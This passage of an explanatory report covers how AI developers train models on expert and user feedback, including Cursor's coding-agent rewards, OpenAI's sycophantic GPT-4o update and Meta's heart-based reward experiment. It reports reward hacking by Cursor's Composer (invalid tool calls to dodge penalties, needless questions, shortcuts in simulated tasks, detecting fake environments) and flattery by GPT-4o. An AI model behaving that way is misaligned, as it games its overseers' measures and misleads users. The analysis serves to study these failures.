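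In its account of this training, Google calls the people who supplied the labels "raters" and does not give their profession. Educators and other teaching experts did judge the finished model. One group played students in conversations with two models, and another read the transcripts, with about three reviewers for each pair. The reviewers preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was based on, by an average of 13%. This figure measures the strength of their preference on a seven-point scale, not the share of comparisons LearnLM won.

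This comparison uses the original model as its baseline, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of the new training data than OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o. It still can't separate the effect of the raters' labels from that of the fine-tuning conversations. The first version of LearnLM relied even less directly on teachers. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) reports that the developers mainly followed automatic scores, which appeared to track human ratings of the model's teaching.

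Google has since added LearnLM's teaching abilities to its main Gemini models. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), 189 educators and teaching experts played students, and 206 then assessed the conversations. Those who played students rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their learning goals, but those who assessed the conversations clearly preferred Gemini. One educator who used ChatGPT-4o wrote, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it a poor tutor. What a rating measures therefore depends on the expert's role as well as their expertise. A developer needs to tell experts whether to judge as a user or as a professional, and to keep the two kinds of rating separate.

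Developers without their own network of specialists can buy their work from companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit doctors, lawyers, bankers and others to write and grade material for AI models. Canvas spent $29.50 on each accepted Hyperscribe rubric, and at that rate 100,000 rubrics would cost almost $3 million. Tasks written by models could replace some of this work. Dai, Liu and colleagues trained two models only on model-written medical tasks, and the larger one improved from 18.9% to 25.5% on PRBench Hard, a set of 550 finance and legal tasks, and from 34.5% to 42.5% on ProfBench, which covers science, finance and consulting. Human specialists wrote both tests, and they may be harder to replace in testing than in training, because models also make mistakes when they write the answer key. When Dai, Liu and colleagues' system generated tasks like those in ProfBench,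 faulty answer keys were the most common problem, at 32% of the cases.

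## Programmers' reactions used as reward at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, records what programmers do with a model's suggestions. Programmers therefore produce a training signal just by working, without the extra click of a thumbs-up or the time that OpenAI's physicians set aside to write and grade answers. The company, also called Cursor, has described the method for two models: Tab, which completes code as a programmer types, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

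### When a suggestion is worth showing

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next change to the code. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keep typing to ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports that the model handled over 400 million requests a day. By comparison, the AI scribe in San Francisco recorded about 100 consultations a day.

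Wrong suggestions distract people, and sometimes nothing in the code indicates what the programmer will do next, so even a perfect model should then show nothing. One solution is a filter. In 2022 a programmer found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model to score each suggestion from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. A filter leaves the main model's weights alone. Cursor wanted to train Tab itself to hold back bad suggestions, and Jackson and colleagues illustrate how with three rewards:

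| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The programmer rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If p is the probability that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is above zero only when p, the chance of acceptance, is greater than 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so showing it is better than showing nothing. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so Tab should hold it back. To set a different threshold t, a developer would give 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, which makes the expected reward p − t. A threshold of 25% means that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion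 and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Nobody tells Tab what p is. The training system observes which suggestions programmers accept and uses a policy gradient, a formula for the change in the weights that would raise the average reward:

∇J = average of [R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the code, a is the action Tab took, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability Tab gave that action. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights.

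The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790 and reject 487 instead of 700. They therefore got about as much help with many fewer interruptions. The acceptance rate alone would not have shown this, since any model can raise its rate by showing only its safest suggestions. Cursor did not publish the actual acceptance rates or say whether the new model differed from the old one in other ways.

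### A new version every five hours

Composer reads and edits files and runs commands for the programmer. Developers train such agents mostly in simulated coding environments. In their March 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They therefore added training on real use.

Cursor releases a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, to people who let the editor choose a model for them. The editor records how they respond. The company's software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which the training system uses to adjust all the weights. Cursor then runs the new version on a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' work. If the results are not significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version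 and the cycle begins again. Each cycle takes about five hours. That leaves little time for testing, considering that a harmful instruction in Claude Code got through several weeks of internal tests.

Cursor has not published Composer's reward formula, but Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how the company judges an agent's work when it compares versions. One measure, the keep rate, is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the programmer's next message for signs that the agent succeeded, such as moving on to another feature, or failed, such as pasting in an error message. Cursor was already using similar measures in November 2025 to evaluate a search tool. Composer's reward probably draws on the same kinds of reaction, and Jackson and colleagues confirm that part of the reward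 depends on the edits Composer makes.

The cycle has to be fast because the policy gradient formula averages over the current model's actions. Suppose Composer asks a question before editing only when a request is very unclear, and programmers respond well. Training on those reactions makes questions more common, so the next version also asks about requests that are fairly clear. The old data contain no reactions to these new questions, so further training on the old data would keep encouraging questions even after programmers had begun to find them annoying. Cursor would need data from the new version to detect the annoyance. For Tab, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step.

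Cursor also needs large batches of data, because single reactions are noisy. A programmer may delete a good edit after changing plans, or complain about a fault that was there before the edit. If programmers keep 80% of edits, the keep rate in a random sample will typically be off by about four percentage points for 100 edits and about 0.4 points for 10,000. One update may improve the true rate by much less than a point, so training on a small batch would mostly reinforce random variation.

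### The test of Composer 1.5

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response latency fell by 10.3%. This evidence is much more direct than what Canvas or OpenAI has published, because Cursor describes how programmers' reactions change a model's weights and then tests versions of the model on real users to compare them.

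The post gives no starting rates, sample size, confidence intervals or duration. It also doesn't specify whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. If 10% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied before, a relative fall of 3.13% would lower the share to 9.7%, but a fall of 3.13 percentage points would lower it to 6.9%. Both changes are probably relative, since the latency figure must be.

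Cursor could distinguish even a fall from 10% to 9.7% from chance. The standard formula requires about 140,000 messages for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, and Cursor has far more traffic than that. The real requirement is higher because messages from the same person are not independent. Cursor has reported that its most engaged 10% of users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all token use over four weeks. If every interaction counts equally, the reward mainly reflects the habits of these heavy users. The feedback in San Francisco was similarly concentrated, with five physicians writing most of the comments.

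The improvement may not mean that the model wrote better code. If the reward included the keep rate and dissatisfied replies, the test shows that training improved the measures it rewarded, but it is not independent evidence of better code. The shorter wait may also have made people less likely to complain, whatever the quality of the answer. Cursor does not say that training on live reactions was the only difference between the two versions.

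### Two ways around a penalty

Composer also learned to avoid low rewards without helping anyone. For example, agents read files and run programs through commands called tool calls, and Cursor's training system originally discarded any example with an invalid one. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it received no low reward for failing them.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training makes attempts less likely. Broken calls are discarded, so training doesn't act on them directly, but they become more common because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a genuine attempt is the better option again. Jackson and colleagues do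 not explain how they found the problem, though a rising share of discarded examples would have been a warning.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function did not discourage questions as they became more frequent, and the share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. Engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

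Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but deliberately, because a programmer loses little when autocomplete shows no suggestion. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets an unnecessary question loses time. Cursor did not publish its new formula, but one possible fix is to penalize questions. If a kept edit earns 1 and a rejected one −1, an edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so a question with a reward of zero scores higher. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, the edit scores higher. If the edit has only a 20% chance of being kept, its expected reward is −0.6, and the question still scores higher. Too large a penalty would encourage Composer to guess.

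In both cases, the rules that turned reactions into numbers were at fault, and an engineer could detect the problem by counting discarded examples or edits. Reward hacking that doesn't change these counts would be harder to find.

### Whether kept code is correct

Programmers sometimes keep code that is wrong. Fixing a small flaw may be more tedious than living with it, and a security hole may have no visible effect until someone exploits it months later. Rewarding kept code could even favour faults that are difficult to see. Suppose two versions of an agent make the same number of mistakes, but the second version's mistakes are subtler:

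| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty edits | 10 | 10 |
| Faulty edits that programmers notice and remove | 5 | 1 |
| Correct edits that programmers remove for other reasons | 5 | 5 |
| Keep rate | 90% | 94% |
| Faulty edits left in the code | 5 | 9 |

Training on the keep rate would favour version B, which leaves almost twice as many faults in the code. Similarly, the doctors in the children's emergency department removed most of the invented statements from AI drafts but left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

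Programmers' satisfaction can also be misleading, because people can enjoy using a tool that saves them no time. A programmer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* compares a language model to a button with a 1% chance of fixing everything, and finds it more enjoyable to keep pressing the button than to debug by hand. This can still happen, although models have improved a great deal since then.

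Cursor could wait longer before judging an edit good, and link edits to later bug fixes or outages. But training needs fresh data. At one version every five hours, a fault that appears after 90 days could come from a model 432 versions old. Such evidence would arrive too late for a live reward and would be better suited to regression tests, or to checking whether a high keep rate predicts fewer faults.

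Jackson and colleagues reply that cheating is harder to hide in real use. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. People trying to get work done are "less forgiving", and each attempted hack becomes a bug report that engineers can use to improve the training.

There is good evidence that simulations have this weakness. Some of the artificial tasks for a later model, Composer 2.5, required it to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model in one case recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. When a real customer asks for a new feature, there are no such traces to find. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says the model can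 sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then tries tricks to earn more reward. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor's staff also saw that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received models.

So live use is a useful check on simulated training, but only for faults that programmers notice. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but the reward may not capture what users want. In their own example of clarifying questions it did not, and engineers discovered this only through monitoring.

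### Later accounts

Cursor has since published little about live reactions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), also from March, describes reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with rewards for correct and concise code. Staff watched the model for odd habits during training and added rewards to discourage them, for example when it began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments. Training on live reactions therefore seems to supplement simulation.

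Cursor trained Composer 2.5, announced in May 2026, with a method that addresses a different limitation. A session can include hundreds of tool calls, and a single reward for the whole session barely indicates which call was wrong. When the model makes a particular mistake, such as calling an unavailable tool, the training system inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model more likely to choose a valid tool. The system then trains the model to give similar probabilities at that point without the hint.

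Cursor does not say that any of these hints came from users, but a clinician's comment that "the cardiologist stopped the warfarin three weeks ago" could in principle serve as one. It would show what was wrong and where, which a deletion or a low score cannot. Cognition, which also trains coding models, found comments valuable too. It designed the reward for its SWE-check agent partly around how soon people in internal trials switched away from the agent, but concluded that how the agent felt to use mattered most.

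Grok 4.5, a model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, came out in July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of how developers worked with agents. A model can learn from such records by predicting them, without anyone turning the developers' reactions into rewards. Cursor does not specify whether it also used the reactions as rewards.

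Programmers' reactions may also become less informative as agents work for longer. In March, programmers' feedback usually came within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected longer tasks to make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result. In September, Lindh's *Introducing Projects* described a feature that keeps track of a project for months and delegates tasks to thousands of agents. Smith's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026) identifies verification as the growing bottleneck. If programmers read less of the code their agents write, keeping it is weaker evidence that it works.

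### Reactions in other professions

Cursor built Grok 4.5 for finance and legal work as well as programming. Engineers specified the reinforcement learning problems and how to verify the solutions, and agents built the training environments. Cursor does not mention using the reactions of lawyers or accountants.

Copying Tab's method would require a reaction that comes quickly, that software can record, and that depends on whether the output was right. Programmers often provide this because they can run the code. Few other professions do so for their work as a whole, but many have tasks with quick checks:

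| Work | What someone can check quickly | What takes longer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Whether a query runs and the totals match | Whether the analysis led to a good decision |
| Accounting | Whether the accounts balance | Whether an auditor accepts them |
| Law | Whether a cited case exists | Whether a court accepts the argument |
| Medicine | Whether a listed drug has an active order | Whether the patient recovers |
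| Teaching | Whether a pupil can solve the next problem | Whether the pupil remembers the method next term |

Software could do several of these quick checks without observing a practitioner. A developer would most need practitioners' reactions to the parts that software can't check, but those reactions are also less reliable.

Suppose the maker of an AI scribe used Tab's reward with a threshold of 95%, so that a line earned 0.05 if the doctor kept it and −0.95 if the doctor deleted it. Suppose also that doctors kept every correct line but missed 75% of the wrong ones, as in the simulation with AI-drafted messages. If q is the probability that a line is correct, then:

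Probability that the doctor keeps the line = q + 0.75(1 − q)

This reaches 95% when q is only 80%, so the scribe would learn to include lines with a one in five chance of being wrong, even though the developer's standard looked strict.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the model varying its behaviour, so that training can favour the actions that get more reward. When this produces a bad suggestion, a programmer can usually undo it in a few seconds, but a doctor who signs a note with the wrong dose may not find out until the patient has taken it.

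## The ChatGPT update in which user ratings outweighed expert doubts

People who ask a chatbot about a business plan or a medical decision can seldom check the answer as quickly as programmers often can by running code, so their ratings may partly reflect how pleasant the answer was to read. In April 2025, OpenAI used such ratings in training a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew that version within days because it flattered people.

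Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when that view conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. Some researchers also include undeserved praise and uncritical emotional support. The April version of GPT-4o did all of these things. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious reports, including one that ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

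### From training to withdrawal

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. As OpenAI explained afterwards, one change turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into an additional reward for reinforcement learning. The new model then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
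| Safety tests | Mainly deliberate misuse, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Hands-on testing | Conversations between the model and OpenAI's own experts | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' complaints and the company's monitoring had made the model's flattery clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model, which reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model's weights, which took about 24 hours.

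The rollback did not remove all of the flattery. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was the previous update, from late March. They also report that chief executive Sam Altman had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version to preserve improvements in maths, science and coding.

### How a second reward can change the winner

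OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A weighted sum shows how this could happen. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to assess a weak business plan, and the training system scores a candid answer and a flattering one. The numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI has not published its rewards or their weights:

Combined reward = (main weight × main reward) + (user weight × user reward)

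| Answer | Main reward | User reward | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one with the first pair of weights and lower with the second, though only the weights have changed. The flattering answer scores higher once users' ratings have more than 37.5% of the weight.

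This also shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause a failure together. Suppose users' ratings start with 20% of the weight, and two changes each add 10 percentage points. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62, but with both, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. OpenAI thinks something similar may have happened, since each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself.

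The effect on the model also depends on how strongly training favours high rewards. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, the formula that Shapira and colleagues use becomes:

New odds of flattery = old odds × exp[β × (reward for flattery − reward for candour)]

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model. If the model flattered people 20% of the time before training and β is 10, the first pair of weights cuts flattery to about 6%, while equal weights raise it to 40%. A small bias in the reward can therefore change behaviour a lot, and doubling β to 20 with equal weights raises flattery to 65%.

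Shapira and colleagues measured this bias in publicly available reward models. They used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers then selected the highest-scoring response from increasingly large sets of candidates, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

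Ratings from a chatbot's own users may be especially prone to this. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people may favour answers that share their mistakes. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman making a similar point. The conjecture is untested, but it applies directly to thumbs-up buttons. Expertise is only partial protection, since a doctor who wrongly believes that a patient still takes warfarin may mark down a summary that correctly leaves it out.

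In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave 398 people one of four versions of the same model, which differed only in their instructions. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering version. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. A developer who used such ratings as a reward might therefore make a model less candid even if users did not particularly want extra praise.

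Users' ratings are unlikely to be the only cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues did not study a reward based on live users' clicks, so their results do not rule out OpenAI's explanation, but they suggest that some sycophancy would have remained without that reward.

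OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the new reward, which would show whether that reward caused the problem.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's expert testers were the company's own model designers, not doctors, lawyers or other outside professionals. They knew its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

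Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. The difference matters because engineers can test for excessive validation more easily than they can act on a report that a model seems "slightly off".

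OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few staff members' impressions, and they chose the numbers. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

Lambert finds the decision understandable. He estimates that such a release involves hundreds of measurements, so it is easy to assume that they cover everything important. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version, and by then the return rate had become an important commercial measure at OpenAI. Lambert doubts that the company was deliberately chasing engagement. He says people who train models' behaviour at several laboratories told him they had more immediate problems.

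Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a new version raises approval from 80% to 82% in ordinary conversations, but encourages something dangerous in one of every 1,000 conversations. Even if every user in those conversations clicked thumbs-down, overall approval would still rise to 81.9%. In practice, some of them would probably click thumbs-up, because the model had told them what they wanted to hear.

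### Weighing a few objections against many ratings

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise without changing what it measures. OpenAI could be confident that users liked the new version, but more ratings of the same kind would not have shown whether its advice was good for them. The testers' objection concerned something the ratings did not measure, so it would have made no sense to count it as a few more votes.

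There are still reasons to trust ratings from many users over the doubts of a few testers. Testers who work together may share tastes that most users don't, and Lambert points out that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down. A company that stopped for every doubt would delay many good updates. Lambert also raises the possibility that the April version was a better assistant for most tasks and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate.

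The case for a veto is that waiting a week would have done OpenAI little harm, while the release exposed hundreds of millions of people to a model that could encourage dangerous decisions. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos's view that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the data often measure the wrong thing.

Whether testers should have a veto depends partly on how often they are right, and OpenAI has not published that figure. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 updates have a serious hidden fault, and testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. They would object to 30 faulty updates and 95 sound ones. A veto would therefore block about three sound updates for every faulty one, but an update released despite an objection would have a 24% chance of a serious fault.

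Staff can avoid much of this trade-off by turning the objection into a test. If the test catches 90% of faulty updates and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones, it would stop 27 of the 30 faulty updates and only about five of the 95 sound ones. For sycophancy, staff could write 200 requests for feedback on bad plans, give them to the old and new models, and have reviewers judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the old model endorsed 10% of the plans and the new one 25%, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

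The test has to resemble the situation that worries the objectors. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated conversations, 94% of sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, often because the model gave in to repeated pressure. A test with one question and one answer would miss most of these failures.

OpenAI should have held the release while it ran such a test. When an objection is too vague to test in time, the company should decide based on the possible harm. It can reasonably rely on users' ratings if testers merely dislike a model's tone, but it should wait if they suspect that the model encourages people to stop taking medicines.

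Outside practitioners are in a weaker position than OpenAI's testers, who could raise their doubts before the release. If ten pharmacists and 9,990 other people rate a model's answers about medicines, the pharmacists supply 0.1% of the ratings. Giving their ratings more weight would help a little, but a rating doesn't show what is wrong with an answer. A developer would need to know which ratings come from pharmacists, collect their reasons, and investigate credible objections even when the average rating is high.

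### Whether sycophancy is now tested and lower

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It did not say who could block a launch or how strong an objection would have to be. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily and offer a choice of personalities.

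In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Dataconomy's *gpt 5 debuts with new chatgpt personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5 the following month with a choice of personalities, and that OpenAI said all of them met its standard on internal sycophancy tests. OpenAI had therefore begun testing for sycophancy, but its claim that the personalities passed is hard to assess without the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model, but OpenAI introduced them because of the model's hacking ability and autonomy, not flattery.

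Reducing flattery hurt ChatGPT's commercial appeal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to that message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

Outside tests suggest that sycophancy has fallen but remains common. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the chat interface but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Results from GPT-5's programming interface also varied over time. In August, the model showed about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed.

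Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 on 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five models failed roughly half or more of the conversations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. Because the conversations were deliberately difficult, these rates do not show how often the models flatter people in ordinary use.

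Telling Astra to put accuracy first cut its sycophantic failures to 3.1%, but the model then ignored or misrepresented users' feelings more often. Its failure rate on a separate set of emotional-support conversations rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A prompt asking for both accuracy and proportionate warmth cut sycophantic failures to 8.2% without making the model colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

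Rankings also depend on the test. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), Google's Gemini models had the lowest rate of any family, 11%, just below OpenAI's GPT models at 12%, but a Gemini model did worst in the simulated conversations. The two studies tested different sets of models, but the contrast is large enough that a developer's claim to have reduced sycophancy means little unless the developer names the test.

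## Experiments that trained models on feedback from use

OpenAI has not published a comparison between its flattering update and the same model trained without users' ratings, but Meta has made such a comparison for a similar signal, the hearts that users can add to chatbot answers they like. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more hearts and tested it on live users.

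### Hearts as a reward

Users add a heart to only about one answer in 1,000. The researchers collected a million examples and trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had in the reward. Training also rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the A/B test | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
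|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

Only the weight differed, so the new reward must have caused these changes. Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 could not show the same for programmers' reactions. The 28% gain is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. But the model also became less helpful and more inclined to end conversations. Answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average answer to get a heart, so the model learned to say goodbye, even to a user who had only typed gibberish.

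The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Hearts would therefore be little help in correcting a medication list.

### What a correction adds to a rating

A low rating shows that an answer was bad, but not what a better one would contain. Suppose a summary gives the wrong dose of a drug, and 16 doses had seemed equally likely to be right. A thumbs-down rules out one of the 16, which provides log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits of information. A correction that names the right dose rules out the other 15 and provides log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If there had been only two possible doses, the thumbs-down would have been as informative as the correction.

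Experiments within a single conversation show a similar pattern. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that telling small models only that they were wrong produced small, inconsistent gains, partly because some questions had few possible answers. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a model answered 81 trivia questions wrongly and was still wrong after one challenge. Further challenges had fixed only three by the tenth turn, whereas supplying the right answer fixed 75–95% of them, depending on the wording.

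Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared several levels of detail. They planted an error in each of a set of good answers, mostly about programming and maths, and asked two models to improve the answers:

| Feedback | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
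| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Writing a comment also takes less work than writing a complete example answer, which is why *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes comments as a middle ground between scores and demonstrations.

Correcting a chatbot in conversation does not change its weights. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of harmful chatbot answers, every model acknowledged the harm and corrected itself when challenged. When the researchers sent the original prompts in new conversations, on the same day and a week later, four of the models failed again at least 99% of the time.

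Self-distillation is one way to make a correction last. Like Cursor's training with hints for Composer 2.5, it teaches the model to behave without the correction as it would have behaved with it. The signal for each token of the model's original answer is:

Signal = ln(probability with the correction / probability without it)

Suppose the model gave "warfarin" a 60% probability in the list of current medicines, but only 3% after reading "the cardiologist stopped the warfarin three weeks ago". The signal is ln(0.03 / 0.60), or about −3.0, so training strongly discourages the word at that point. If the name of a correctly listed blood-pressure drug goes from 90% to 91%, its signal is only about 0.01. A thumbs-down used as a reward would have discouraged both words.

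The method depends on the model using the correction well, and very small models may not. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that such models became more likely to repeat a failed action after seeing it fail. For one model, the probability rose from 9% to 86%.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested which kind of feedback works best in training. They trained a small model on 282 maths problems in three ways, then had each version attempt 30 new problems 12 times each. The model solved 19.7% on average when trained with a reward for right answers only, 30.6% with self-distillation from a complete correct solution, and 35.8% with a critique that repeated the model's correct steps and rewrote the wrong ones.

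Kara and Ersoy explain that a separate solution differs from the model's in wording and method even where the model was right, so training on it also discourages correct steps. This suggests that a clinician's edits to a draft may be better training material than a note the clinician writes from scratch. The evidence is preliminary because the critiques came from a larger model and the researchers picked each method's best checkpoint using the same 30 problems. With so few problems, the five-point advantage of critiques over solutions could be due to chance.

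### Training on users' complaints

Real users rarely write careful critiques. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used two public collections of chatbot conversations, in which people often complained or rephrased a request after a poor answer. GPT-4o-mini found the complaints and wrote two sets of new answers to the original requests. It was given only the request for one set, and both the request and the complaint for the other. The researchers then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations at a time. They also tried training the models on whether users had reacted well or badly, without using what the users wrote.

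These are the scores with one of the collections, WildChat:

| Training | Short questions: Vicuna | Short questions: Mistral | Harder questions: Vicuna | Harder questions: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Good or bad reactions only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint not used | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

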